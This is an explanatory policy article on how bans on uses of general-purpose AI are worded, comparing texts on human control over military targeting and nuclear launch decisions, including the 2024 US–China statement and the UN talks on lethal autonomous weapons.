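# How to define prohibited uses of general-purpose AI

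## What a ban on an AI use has to define

A use prohibition forbids doing something with a technology but leaves possession of it lawful. For example, people may own cars but may not drive them drunk. Governments, legislatures and companies have begun to write such rules for artificial intelligence. Some would stop AI from launching nuclear weapons or choosing human targets, and others would stop it from deciding by itself whether a person gets a loan.

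Many bans on AI uses have to deal with general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and aren't built for a single application. The same model can draft a newsletter and sort satellite reports. A ban on one use has to describe that use in words that distinguish it from the others, and the usual terms ("human control", "autonomous", "decision") each have several meanings.

### Why forbid the use and not the model

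Arms control has mostly dealt with objects that inspectors can count. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), a former US national security adviser, explains that AI fits this approach badly, partly because algorithms are far harder to count than warheads. The same AI model can also both advance scientific research and help deliver lethal force, whereas a fairly clear line separates nuclear power from nuclear weapons.

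An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Once its developer has published it, nobody can recall it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor usage, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls, and the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds no way to roll back every existing copy. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), users download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and people have retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

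National borders do little to slow the spread of open models. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) that China blocks Hugging Face, yet 41 percent of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies. They add that the American and Chinese governments both regard open models as too valuable to give up. A Chinese expert quoted in aisafetychina's *China US launch AI dialogue* would discuss red lines for AI in nuclear command, but she warns against turning open-source models into a security matter.

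The American and Chinese governments talk about uses of AI. In 2024 their presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a meeting in September 2026, the Chinese government's summary included the broader sentence that "AI must be kept under human control", while the American summary included plans for a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026) compares the two summaries in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* and observes that neither the dialogue nor the channel comes with any means of enforcement or verification. Stokes (2025) had already urged both governments to work out how they would implement and verify the nuclear commitment.

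Experts disagree about how much further the talks should go. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. He would break nuclear systems down into deployment and decision-making steps and look for red lines that both sides can accept. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the talks to remain an exchange of technical best practice, with red lines coming, if at all, only after trust has grown. They think neither side conceded anything in the 2024 statement, since each would have kept humans in charge anyway. Precise wording matters more for red lines than for technical exchange. Engineers can compare testing methods without agreeing on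 what "autonomous" means, but a government needs to know what a red line prohibits before it accuses another of crossing it.

The argument from irreversibility also weakens the case for use prohibitions. A developer who cannot recall a downloaded model also cannot see what its new owner does with it, and a pledge between two governments binds nobody else who holds a copy. Even the two governments would find it hard to check each other's compliance. Colin Kahl, one of three experts who reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, observes that an outsider can barely tell whether a drone carries AI software. A use prohibition is the remaining option when a ban on the object looks hopeless, and it depends mostly on how the prohibited use is defined.

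### The parts of a prohibition

A hypothetical ban might read, "No army may knowingly let an AI system choose people to attack, except in self-defence." Each of its six parts can be defined too broadly or too narrowly.

| Part of the rule | Wording that catches too much | Wording that catches too little |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds ("no army") | "No army or supplier" catches a cloud company that rents out servers and cannot see what runs on them | "No army" leaves free an intelligence agency with its own armed drones |
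| Which system ("an AI system") | "Any software" catches a spreadsheet that sorts names by rank | "Any fully autonomous weapon" leaves free a program that writes target lists and fires nothing |
| Which function ("choose") | "Help to choose" catches the translation of an intercepted phone call | "Make the final choice" leaves free a program that cuts ten thousand names to three |
| Which target or effect ("people") | "People or objects" catches a gun that shoots down incoming rockets | "People" may leave free a program that picks houses with families asleep inside |
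| What state of mind ("knowingly") | With no such word, the rule catches a commander whose system an intruder has secretly switched to automatic | "Knowingly" leaves free a commander who takes care never to ask where the list came from |
| Which exceptions ("except in self-defence") | With no exception, the rule catches guards who use an automatic gun against attackers storming their base | "Except in self-defence" leaves free a government that describes its whole war as self-defence |

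Real wordings have the same problems. On November 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what Presidents Trump and Xi had just agreed in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". SI ("super intelligence") is the administration's name for AI. The phrase "any military decisions" covers even the reordering of spare parts. "Major" may exclude a missile fired at a single car. "Involved" is weaker still, because it could describe the technician who switched the system on that morning. In Bessent's first phrase, the machine makes the decision and the human takes some part in it, which comes close to reversing the 2024 formula. He was speaking on television,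 and diplomats may have more precise wording on paper.

Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary by Chinese security experts, contains the clearest example of a system defined too narrowly. It repeats the Chinese government's five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in the mission, nobody can stop it after activation, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns to act in ways humans cannot predict. If a weapon must have all five features to count, the definition covers only a weapon that it is hard to imagine any army wanting, and a manufacturer can avoid it by adding an off switch.

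The same glossary draws an unclear line between functions. It describes a "killing chain" of observation, orientation, decision and action, and treats autonomy outside that chain as harmless from a humanitarian point of view. It gives a reconnaissance drone as an example of a system outside the chain, but reconnaissance is observation, the first link. Whether the drone belongs to the chain depends on who receives its pictures and what they do next, which can't be determined by inspecting the drone.

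Diplomats pay too little attention to intent. Sisson separates intentional uses of military AI from accidental and unauthorised ones, and Kahl suggests that the two governments write shared definitions of each. Without shared definitions, a government could claim that its own attack was a malfunction, or mistake the other's malfunction for an attack.

### One model, four steps, one click

An imaginary military operations centre has a general-purpose model on its network. Radar tracks, drone footage and intercepted messages arrive faster than the staff can review them, and the model condenses them into a page of text. It then ranks a dozen possible targets and drafts a strike order for the top one, with coordinates, a weapon and a time. An officer reads the draft and clicks "approve", and the model sends the order to the unit that will fire.

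This example is not based on any single real system, but each part is ordinary enough. Lonergan's list of military uses of AI includes intelligence analysis, decision support, targeting recommendations, command and control, and "back office" work. In the example, one model performs all four steps, from the summary to the sending, with the same parameters. Only its instructions and the other programs it can access change. The centre has no separate "targeting AI" for a treaty to outlaw, and the model that ranks targets may also answer the staff's questions about leave.

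A ban has to define which step is the decision. A person acts at the click, but the officer who clicks knows only what the summary included. If the model left out a report of children in the courtyard, no later step restores it. The ranking cut twelve possibilities to one before the officer saw an order, and the draft set the weapon and the hour, which may affect how many bystanders die.

Expert definitions do not resolve this. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American counterpart to the Chinese glossary, defines a "decision point" as a point in space and time at which a commander or staff expects to make a key decision. The Chinese experts describe a process in which a commander receives an order, works out what the superior intends, judges the situation and settles what the troops will do. The click could count as the decision under the American definition,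 but under the Chinese one much of the judging has already happened inside the model. One stage of the American glossary's "chain of decision" is target validation, which includes reviewing whether the target complies with the law of war. No step in the operations centre has that name, so the officer may be doing it while reading the draft, or nobody may be doing it.

### Three readings of "human control"

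A rule can require human control over the strike instead of using the word "decision". "Human control" has at least three readings, and each would require the operations centre to work differently.

Under the strictest definition of human control, a person must approve each action before the system can take it. Engineers call this a human in the loop. The Chinese glossary defines "meaningful human control" this way, as human confirmation at critical points such as target verification, targeting and the moment before a strike. The operations centre would not meet this definition, because it requires only a single click at the end.

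Under a looser reading, the model may send orders by itself as long as the officer supervises its work and can reorder the ranking, correct a draft or take over. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) similarly defines meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them.

The person may instead keep only a veto. For example, the model displays an order and sends it after sixty seconds unless the officer presses "stop". The officer cannot amend the order.

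If the officer does not respond, the strike goes ahead under a veto rule but not under an approval rule. It also goes ahead under supervision, although the supervisor has had a chance to shape the order beforehand.

The familiar "loop" terms don't fully distinguish degrees of human control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) uses "in the loop" for machines that deliver force only on a human command, "on the loop" for those that a human can override, and "out of the loop" for those that select targets and strike without human input. "On the loop" therefore covers both an active supervisor and a person who has only a stop button. In his reply to Sisson, Sun insists that the arrangements are not interchangeable. He would eventually let some logistics and surveillance systems run without a human, but he requires nuclear command and lethal targeting to be strictly in or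 on the loop. Taken literally, "in or on" allows a nuclear command system to act by itself while an officer watches.

None of the three readings covers what the person knows. The American glossary's definition of meaningful human control is almost entirely about knowledge: operators make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to judge whether the action is lawful, and are properly trained on a tested weapon. It does not specify the steps at which a human must confirm anything. The Chinese definition does, but it leaves out knowledge. An officer who clicks three times on a screen he does not understand could satisfy the Chinese wording, while a well-briefed commander who releases a weapon that then finds its own targets might satisfy the American one. According to a speaker in a Brookings transcript (2025), the two teams began writing glossaries because the lack of shared definitions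 was limiting their talks. The glossaries are unofficial, and they show the disagreement without resolving it. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), no definition of meaningful human control is universally accepted, and the United States objects to the term as subjective and ambiguous.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) adds that operators must know that the system is reliable and suited to the situation. It illustrates control with an expert archer, who senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull. The officer in the operations centre may have no similar sense of when the model's summaries are wrong.

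A ban also has to define how long a person must have to think and how old their decision may be when a weapon strikes. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that abruptly hands control to its driver in a difficult spot on the highway. The driver was never in control, because the design left too little time and awareness to act. The paper also considers a torpedo, which carries out a decision that people made earlier, at launch. National leaders can also have too little time to think. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), the experts warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government minutes to judge whether the other side had attacked.

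Suppose one officer must approve every order but has four seconds for each and sees only coordinates. Another can only veto orders, but has twenty minutes for each and sees the original footage. A rule that requires human approval would allow the first arrangement and prohibit the second, though the second officer is much more likely to catch a mistake. Sun writes more generally that in many systems with a human nominally in or on the loop, the human's role has shrunk to formal approval. Experiments can show how often people in that position simply accept what the machine proposes, a tendency called automation bias.

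### Model, deployment, workflow

A drafter must also choose whether the ban applies to a model, a deployment or a workflow. A model is a set of trained parameters, in practice a large file. A deployment is a model installed for particular users, with its access rules, safeguards and connections to other systems. A workflow is the sequence of human and machine steps that leads from information to action.

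In the operations centre, a ban on the model would forbid the army to have it, even for harmless summaries and leave enquiries. A rule limited to "military models" might not cover it at all, because modern weapon systems use models that developers first made for civilian purposes, as *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out. A ban on the deployment could forbid any connection between the model and the network that carries orders. That would remove the fourth step but leave the other three, and an officer could still copy the draft across by hand. A ban on the workflow could require an officer who has seen the original sensor reports to pick the target before any order goes out. It would apply whichever model the army used, but someone would have to be in the room, or read accurate logs, to know whether the staff obeyed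 it.

Who can comply with a ban depends on whether it applies to the model, the deployment or the workflow. The developer decides whether to release the model, the host sets the terms of deployment, and the commander arranges the workflow. If the army has downloaded an open-weight model, it is its own host, so the organisation that the ban is supposed to restrain is also the one that can monitor the deployment or switch it off.

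## Nuclear weapons: the 2024 US–China statement on human control

The best-known rule on AI and nuclear weapons is a one-sentence statement from a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House's summary, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their governments issued no joint document, and China's foreign ministry published its own summary.

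Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces both governments' readouts. The presidents "stressed" the need for human control in the Chinese text and "affirmed" it in the American one, but the sentence is otherwise the same in English. In the surrounding American paragraph, the leaders also affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems and stress that they should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese paragraph mentions international cooperation and "AI for good and for all" but neither of those points, so the nuclear sentence is the only one about military matters that appears in both.

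The sentence does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" and is connected to AI only by its place in a paragraph on the subject. Read literally, it would apply equally to a mechanical trigger. It is also weaker than a promise, because the presidents affirmed a need but neither committed to act by a certain date or to report to anyone.

Journalists often made the statement sound stronger than it was. Free Malaysia Today's headline, *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), refers to control of the weapons, which is broader than control of the decision to use them. In *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, Liang (2024) describes the two presidents as renewing a commitment to the "human-in-the-loop principle", but neither readout uses that phrase.

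### How Sullivan explained it

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told journalists that the Lima statement did not come from any fear that either country was about to hand its weapons to an AI, Free Malaysia Today reported. He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start. China had never made such a statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024).

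By January 2026 Sullivan was putting more emphasis on how hard it had been to secure the sentence, which took more than a year to negotiate. He wrote that Chinese officials are sceptical of American risk-reduction proposals in general, and that by agreeing, China would be seen to break with Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Relations on nuclear matters were also poor at the time. China had broken off talks on nuclear risk reduction in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

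Sullivan defends the result as proof that the two countries could manage a risk together while competing. He does not argue that either country changed how it handles its weapons, so his account is compatible with MacCarthy and Schonander's view that neither side conceded anything.

### Whether later texts go further

No published US–China text from 2025 or 2026 goes further on nuclear weapons than the 2024 statement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) describes the deal that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea, which covers matters such as fentanyl ingredients and rare earths. In Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed on a "constructive" relationship "of strategic stability", which Davenport takes to be as much about politics and economics as about the military balance. Trump told reporters that they had discussed "denuclearization",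 but the Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control.

The September 2026 summit in Washington produced only procedures. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which include the AI dialogue and the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports faster work on military crisis communications. These measures may help in an emergency, but they do not prohibit any use of AI.

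Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the November meeting in Shenzhen is broader than the Lima sentence because it includes conventional operations. In one version, reported by AsiaOne, neither country should start a major military operation unless a human has some part in it. That would cover a nuclear strike, but a person can have a part in a launch without controlling it. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wants the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", with no mention of military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

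Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that governments fairly easily disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The Lima sentence remains the most specific wording on nuclear weapons that the American and Chinese governments share.

### From sensor to launch

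How much the sentence prohibits depends on what "the decision to use" includes. The table follows the American procedure, which is the best documented, for the case where another country has fired missiles at the United States and the president considers firing back before they land.

| Step | What happens | Narrow reading of "the decision to use" | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later | Outside | Outside, since only machines can do it |
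| Warning | Crews judge whether the signals are real missiles and alert their commanders | Outside | Inside |
| Assessment | Officers estimate how many missiles are coming, from whom and at what targets | Outside | Inside |
| Options | A senior commander briefs the president on strike plans that the military prepared in advance | Outside | Inside |
| Presidential order | The president chooses a plan, or chooses to wait | Inside | Inside |
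| Authentication | The president proves his identity with a code, and launch crews check that the order is genuine | Outside | Inside |
| Launch | Crews turn their keys, after which nobody can recall the missiles | Outside | Inside |

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia or China to the United States. One launched from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15 minutes, or less. Detection and assessment use up the first several minutes, and the order then needs a few more to reach the crews and take effect. By the usual estimates, the president would have six to ten minutes to decide, but there might be almost no time if a submarine attacked Washington. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar scope.

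A president faces the deadline only if they want to launch before the warheads arrive. Submarines at sea would survive the attack and could retaliate hours or days later. But the American and Russian militaries keep the option of launching on warning, and the Pentagon's yearly reports on China describe it moving toward the same option.

On the narrow reading, the Lima sentence allows a general-purpose model to classify the satellite signals, estimate the size of the attack and cut the list of strike plans to two, as long as the president picks one of them. The model could then send the order to missiles that have no crews. On the wide reading, people have to control whatever shapes the president's choice and whatever carries it out. The word "decision" favours the narrow reading, but "control" favours the wide one, since a president who cannot check any of the facts hardly controls the outcome.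 Neither readout settles which reading is correct.

### Three longer formulas

Three American or allied texts are more explicit. The first is a 2022 joint commitment by the United States, Britain and France, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023). The second is the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, published later that year. The third is the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a clause on AI in the defence authorization act for the 2025 fiscal year, the annual law on military policy and spending.

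| | Lima sentence | US, British and French commitment | Nuclear Posture Review | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people must do | "human control" | "human control and involvement" | keep "a human 'in the loop'" | "positive human actions" |
| At which point | "the decision" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | "execution of decisions" |
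| Whose decision | Not specified | "sovereign decisions" | "decisions by the President" | "decisions by the President" |
| About what | "to use" the weapons | their "employment" | to "initiate and terminate" their employment | their "employment" |
| Verb | leaders affirm or stress a "need" | governments "will maintain" | the United States "will maintain" | AI "should not compromise" |

The word "informing" makes the largest difference. It extends the allied commitment and the Posture Review beyond the president's choice to the warning, assessment and options that precede it, while "executing" adds the authentication and launch that follow. With both words, the scope of these documents comes close to the wide reading of the Lima sentence.

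The allied commitment and the Posture Review differ mainly in the human role they require. Under the Posture Review, a human in the loop has to approve each action, while the allied commitment's "control and involvement" might also allow an officer who only supervises. It is hard to see what "involvement" adds to control. The Posture Review is also the only one of the four texts that explicitly mentions the decision to stop using nuclear weapons.

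Neither text defines "critical", which leaves a loophole in both. The Biden administration's October 2024 framework on AI in national security shows how that loophole might work. Liang reports that the framework turned the Posture Review formula into a prohibition on using AI to remove the human in the loop, and no agency can get a waiver. But it also permits intelligence reports that rest "solely" on AI output if the reader gets sufficient warning. Suppose a model writes a report that Chinese missile brigades have left their bases. An agency may circulate it as ordinary intelligence. If a crisis begins the next day, the same report informs a nuclear decision, although no officer approved it for that use. Drafters can separate nuclear intelligence from other intelligence on paper, but a general-purpose model writes both, and readers decide later how to use each report.

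Section 1638 instead declares a policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle of positive human actions in carrying out the president's decisions. The word "positive" is useful because it means that a person has to act before a weapon fires. A system that leaves people only a veto would violate the principle, although its designers could say that a human was in control. The mention of validation is also useful, because validation is the authentication step and none of the other texts singles it out.

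But the principle applies only to execution, and nothing in the policy covers how the president comes to believe that missiles are on their way. The clause begins with the benefits of AI, whose "considered use" could strengthen the security of early warning networks and make planning more efficient. The policy also does not restrict the use of AI to decide whether a warning network's alarms are real, which is a broader task than protecting the network from intruders.

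### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new satellite warning system alerted a Soviet bunker near Moscow to one American missile launch and then four more. The computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines.

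Historians disagree about how close the incident came to causing a war, because Soviet commanders would probably have checked the radars too. It is still a good test of the formulas. Suppose the Soviet government had replaced Petrov with software that passed every high-rated alarm straight to the leadership.

Read narrowly, the Lima sentence would allow it, because the Soviet leader would still have made the decision, though with a screen in front of him reporting an attack. Section 1638 would also allow it, because the false data came from a sensor and played no part in validating or executing an order. The Posture Review and the allied commitment would both forbid it if judging an alarm counts as "critical to informing" the leader, and it is hard to think of a clearer case.

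However, the two stricter formulas would only have required a person in Petrov's position. An officer who believed the computer and passed the alarm on would have complied with them. Petrov's scepticism helped in 1983, as did a second kind of sensor that did not depend on the satellites. None of the four texts requires either, and experiments on automation bias suggest that people cannot be relied on to be sceptical.

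### Perimeter

Perimeter is a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack has killed the country's leaders. It entered service in the mid-1980s, and Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from retired Soviet officers, whose accounts differ in places. In the usual version, it works as follows:

1. During a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
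2. Sensors for light, radiation, pressure and ground tremors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether its links to the military high command still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers act, command rockets take off and broadcast launch orders by radio to the missiles that remain.

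Soviet planners also considered a version of Perimeter without the officers, in which the sensors would have triggered the rockets directly. By most accounts they rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

Because the Lima sentence refers to human control and doesn't mention AI, it covers 1980s Perimeter, which nobody would call an AI system and which a rule about "AI" might miss. The leader who switches Perimeter on has arguably already decided to use the weapons if certain conditions are met. If so, the narrow reading permits even the version without officers. But if the decision comes at the moment of launch, no human makes it in that version.

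Section 1638 is much clearer here than on the false alarm. Applied to an American version of Perimeter, it would allow the design in which officers have to act before anything fires and rule out the automatic one. The Posture Review is stricter. The system's finding that the high command is dead is surely critical to executing the leader's conditional order, and no person approves that finding. Read strictly, the Review's phrase "all actions" would therefore rule out both designs unless the officers could confirm for themselves that their superiors were dead.

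A launch decision made in advance can still be left to people to carry out. Each British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, who open them only if the government appears to have been destroyed. Britain could sign the 2022 commitment without changing this practice, because people carry out all the critical steps, from writing the instructions to concluding that the government has been destroyed and firing any missiles.

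### Whether to leave the sentence vague

The best argument for the short sentence is that the US dropped a longer one from a declaration it hoped many countries would endorse. The State Department put the allied commitment into a draft declaration on responsible military AI in February 2023 and had taken it out by November. Bonnie Jenkins, the department's senior arms control official, told reporters that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion and that the passage could become a "stumbling block". Breaking Defense counted 45 other countries that had by then endorsed the declaration without the nuclear passage. In the same article, Joe Wang, a former State Department official, said that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" on keeping AI away from the launch decision. Agreement on the longer sentence's "informing and executing" was harder to get, even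 though the declaration was not binding.

The vague wording also keeps useful software lawful. Petrov's computer misidentified sunlight as a rocket, an error that a better program might have avoided. A ban on AI anywhere in the warning system could leave officers with worse alarms. The United States would probably also have rejected such a ban, since Congress was writing its support for AI in warning networks into law within weeks of the Lima meeting. More exact wording would not have made cheating easier to detect, because neither country can inspect the other's command software.

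The argument against the sentence is that it prohibits something nobody was planning to do, and Sullivan's own remarks in Lima support this. A leader with six minutes to decide has little choice but to accept the assessment that arrives with the alarm, and if a model wrote that assessment, the decision may be mostly made before the leader hears of it. Perry World House similarly warns against starting from the image of an algorithm launching weapons by itself, because the military effects of AI depend more on how organisations build it into training and routines than on what any one model can do. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts warned in September 2026 that AI could also interfere with a nuclear command network, and that they proposed safeguards that build on the Lima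 principle.

A vague sentence can also hide a disagreement. Chinese diplomats have defined autonomous weapons very narrowly, as their five features show. If they read "human control" as narrowly, China would think a Chinese warning system that runs without people complied with the Lima sentence, the United States would think it a breach, and each government would learn of the other's reading during a crisis.

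The case for vagueness was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Sullivan offered the sentence as a starting point, and two years later nothing has been added to it. Perry World House considers the common objection, that the technology moves too fast for a more exact text, overstated: militaries adopt new systems slowly, so an agreement reached today would apply to capabilities that stay in flux for years rather than months. A more exact text could require a person to compare readings from two independent kinds of sensor before any attack warning reaches a leader, whatever software processed the readings. This would still allow AI in warning systems, and it would follow Sun Chenghao's suggestion of looking for red lines step by step. The rule would have applied to Petrov's bunker, and it would not depend on how anyone defines "the decision".

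## The UN talks on autonomous weapons: defining a system by what it can do

The Lima sentence covers only nuclear weapons. For other weapons, governments have mostly worked on definitions in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts landmines, blinding lasers and other arms. They first discussed autonomous weapons there in 2014 (Moyes, *Target profiles*, 2020). In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group works by consensus, so one country can block a sentence.

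The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised between sessions. The group adopted its report on September 4, 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Paragraph 25 describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is. Later paragraphs forbid some uses of such systems and restrict others, so a weapon that fits the description is not automatically illegal.

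### How the definition changed

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of December 18, 2025, describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The Chair issued a new version in June 2026 and revised the paragraph again on August 31, the first day of the final session.

| Element | December 2025 | June 2026 | August 31, 2026 |
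|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts belong together | "functionally integrated" | "functionally integrated" | "operate together" |
| Kind of force | Not specified | Not specified | "with lethal force" |
| People set only the characteristics of targets | System stays inside the definition | Stays inside | Stays inside |
| People pick the target themselves | Not covered | A "specific target or group of targets" takes the system outside | A specific target or "specific group of targets" does so, if people also determine "the moment of engagement" |

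The wording kept changing after August 31. On the last day, hours before adoption, the Chair displayed a version with the words "is capable of" and recorded how the group understood it. His remarks come from a United Nations transcript, which is produced by speech recognition and is not an official record. The transcript for August 31, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), has "little force" in place of "lethal force" in places, and it seems to omit a "not" from a Mexican proposal, which reverses the meaning. On capability, at least, the Chair's remarks agree with the official drafts, which use "can". The final report is the authority for exact wording, and is listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

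### Identify, select and engage

Identifying a target means recognising what an object is, for example that it is a rocket launcher. Selecting it means choosing it for attack, and engaging it means using force against it. An operator who switches on a weapon and programs its route has not intervened in any of these three steps.

The Chair dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. Including the word can narrow the definition. If a system must perform all three tasks by itself to meet the definition, a manufacturer could have an operator press "confirm" whenever the software labels something a tank, and then argue that a human does the identifying. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the Chair added the clause on target parameters to address such concerns. Under that clause, a weapon can still meet the definition when a person tells it what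 to look for.

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the group should have gone back to two verbs, "select" and "engage", to define an autonomous weapon, and counted identification as part of selection. His reason is that people always do part of the identifying and selecting, even for a highly autonomous weapon, because they choose the category of target, build the profile that the sensors will match and set how close a match must be. His definition would make it harder to use the "confirm" button to avoid being covered.

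Delegates spent more of the final session on the word "lethal". Panama's delegate asked whether the definition would exclude a weapon that causes a civilian to lose a limb, and pointed out that the law of armed conflict does not define "lethal force". The Chair replied that he needed the words to get consensus. He relied on a separate clause, already in the December draft, that keeps a system within the definition even if people can also use it without killing anyone. Australia's delegate explained that the weapon must be able to use lethal force, but a particular attack with it need not kill.

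### Capability instead of design

India proposed replacing "can" with "designed to". China wanted the definition to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate gave the example of a device that lights up a battlefield or marks targets but might kill someone by accident.

The Chair replied with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War, which was designed to shoot down aircraft but proved extremely effective against tanks. He added that a designer's intentions are not always clear. On the last day, he stated that the definition does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered proposals to base it on either but had not adopted them.

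The United States has proposed a third test in a submission to the talks. It favours definitions based on "the purpose or function for which the machine is being used", and warns that technical criteria would go out of date. Suppose an army buys drones made for inspecting crops, adds explosives and installs software that lets them find and hit vehicles. China's test would probably exclude them because nobody designed the original drones to kill, although the army did make its changes for that purpose. The American test depends on what the soldiers rely on the drones to do. The Chair's test would cover the drones as soon as the combined system can find, choose and strike a target by itself.

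A capability test has drawbacks too. It would cover the many air defence systems that can already shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an operator. Czechia's delegate warned against automatically including defensive systems that have only seconds to react. But inclusion would restrict those systems, not ban them. France's delegate said that weapons left out of the definition remain subject to the law of armed conflict.

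China's proposal is much less extreme than its five features of an "unacceptable" weapon, which include having no off switch. But a manufacturer could still avoid it by choosing how to describe the product. The Chair's test is better on this point because it depends on the weapon itself rather than the manufacturer's account of its purpose.

### A group people fix and a class the system searches

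The exception for targets that people have chosen is the hardest part of paragraph 25 to apply. On the last day, the Chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If people define only a class of targets and the system chooses objects within it, the system still meets the definition.

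Suppose a surveillance drone films six armoured vehicles parked beside a bridge. An officer studies the footage, decides to attack those six and launches small attack drones at them. The drones divide the vehicles among themselves. The exception applies because the officer has fixed the group of targets.

The next day the officer has no footage but expects armour in the same valley. She launches identical drones with instructions to destroy any armoured vehicle they find before dusk. People have chosen the type of target, the place and the time, but the drones identify the vehicles and select which to attack, so the drones meet the definition. The Lieber Institute article describes a real weapon that works like this, the Israeli Harpy. It circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library of hostile air defences and dives on a match. Its users don't need to know beforehand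 where any radar is.

Several delegations, following the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh's delegate explained that a "specific group" might let a system pick individuals out of a broader category, whereas "specific targets" would require a person to have chosen each one. In the first example, a seventh vehicle that joined the six after launch could belong to "the formation at the bridge", although the officer never decided to attack it. The Chair kept his word order, arguing that the alternative made "group" superfluous. His explanation excludes broad categories but does not settle whether the system may attack the seventh vehicle.

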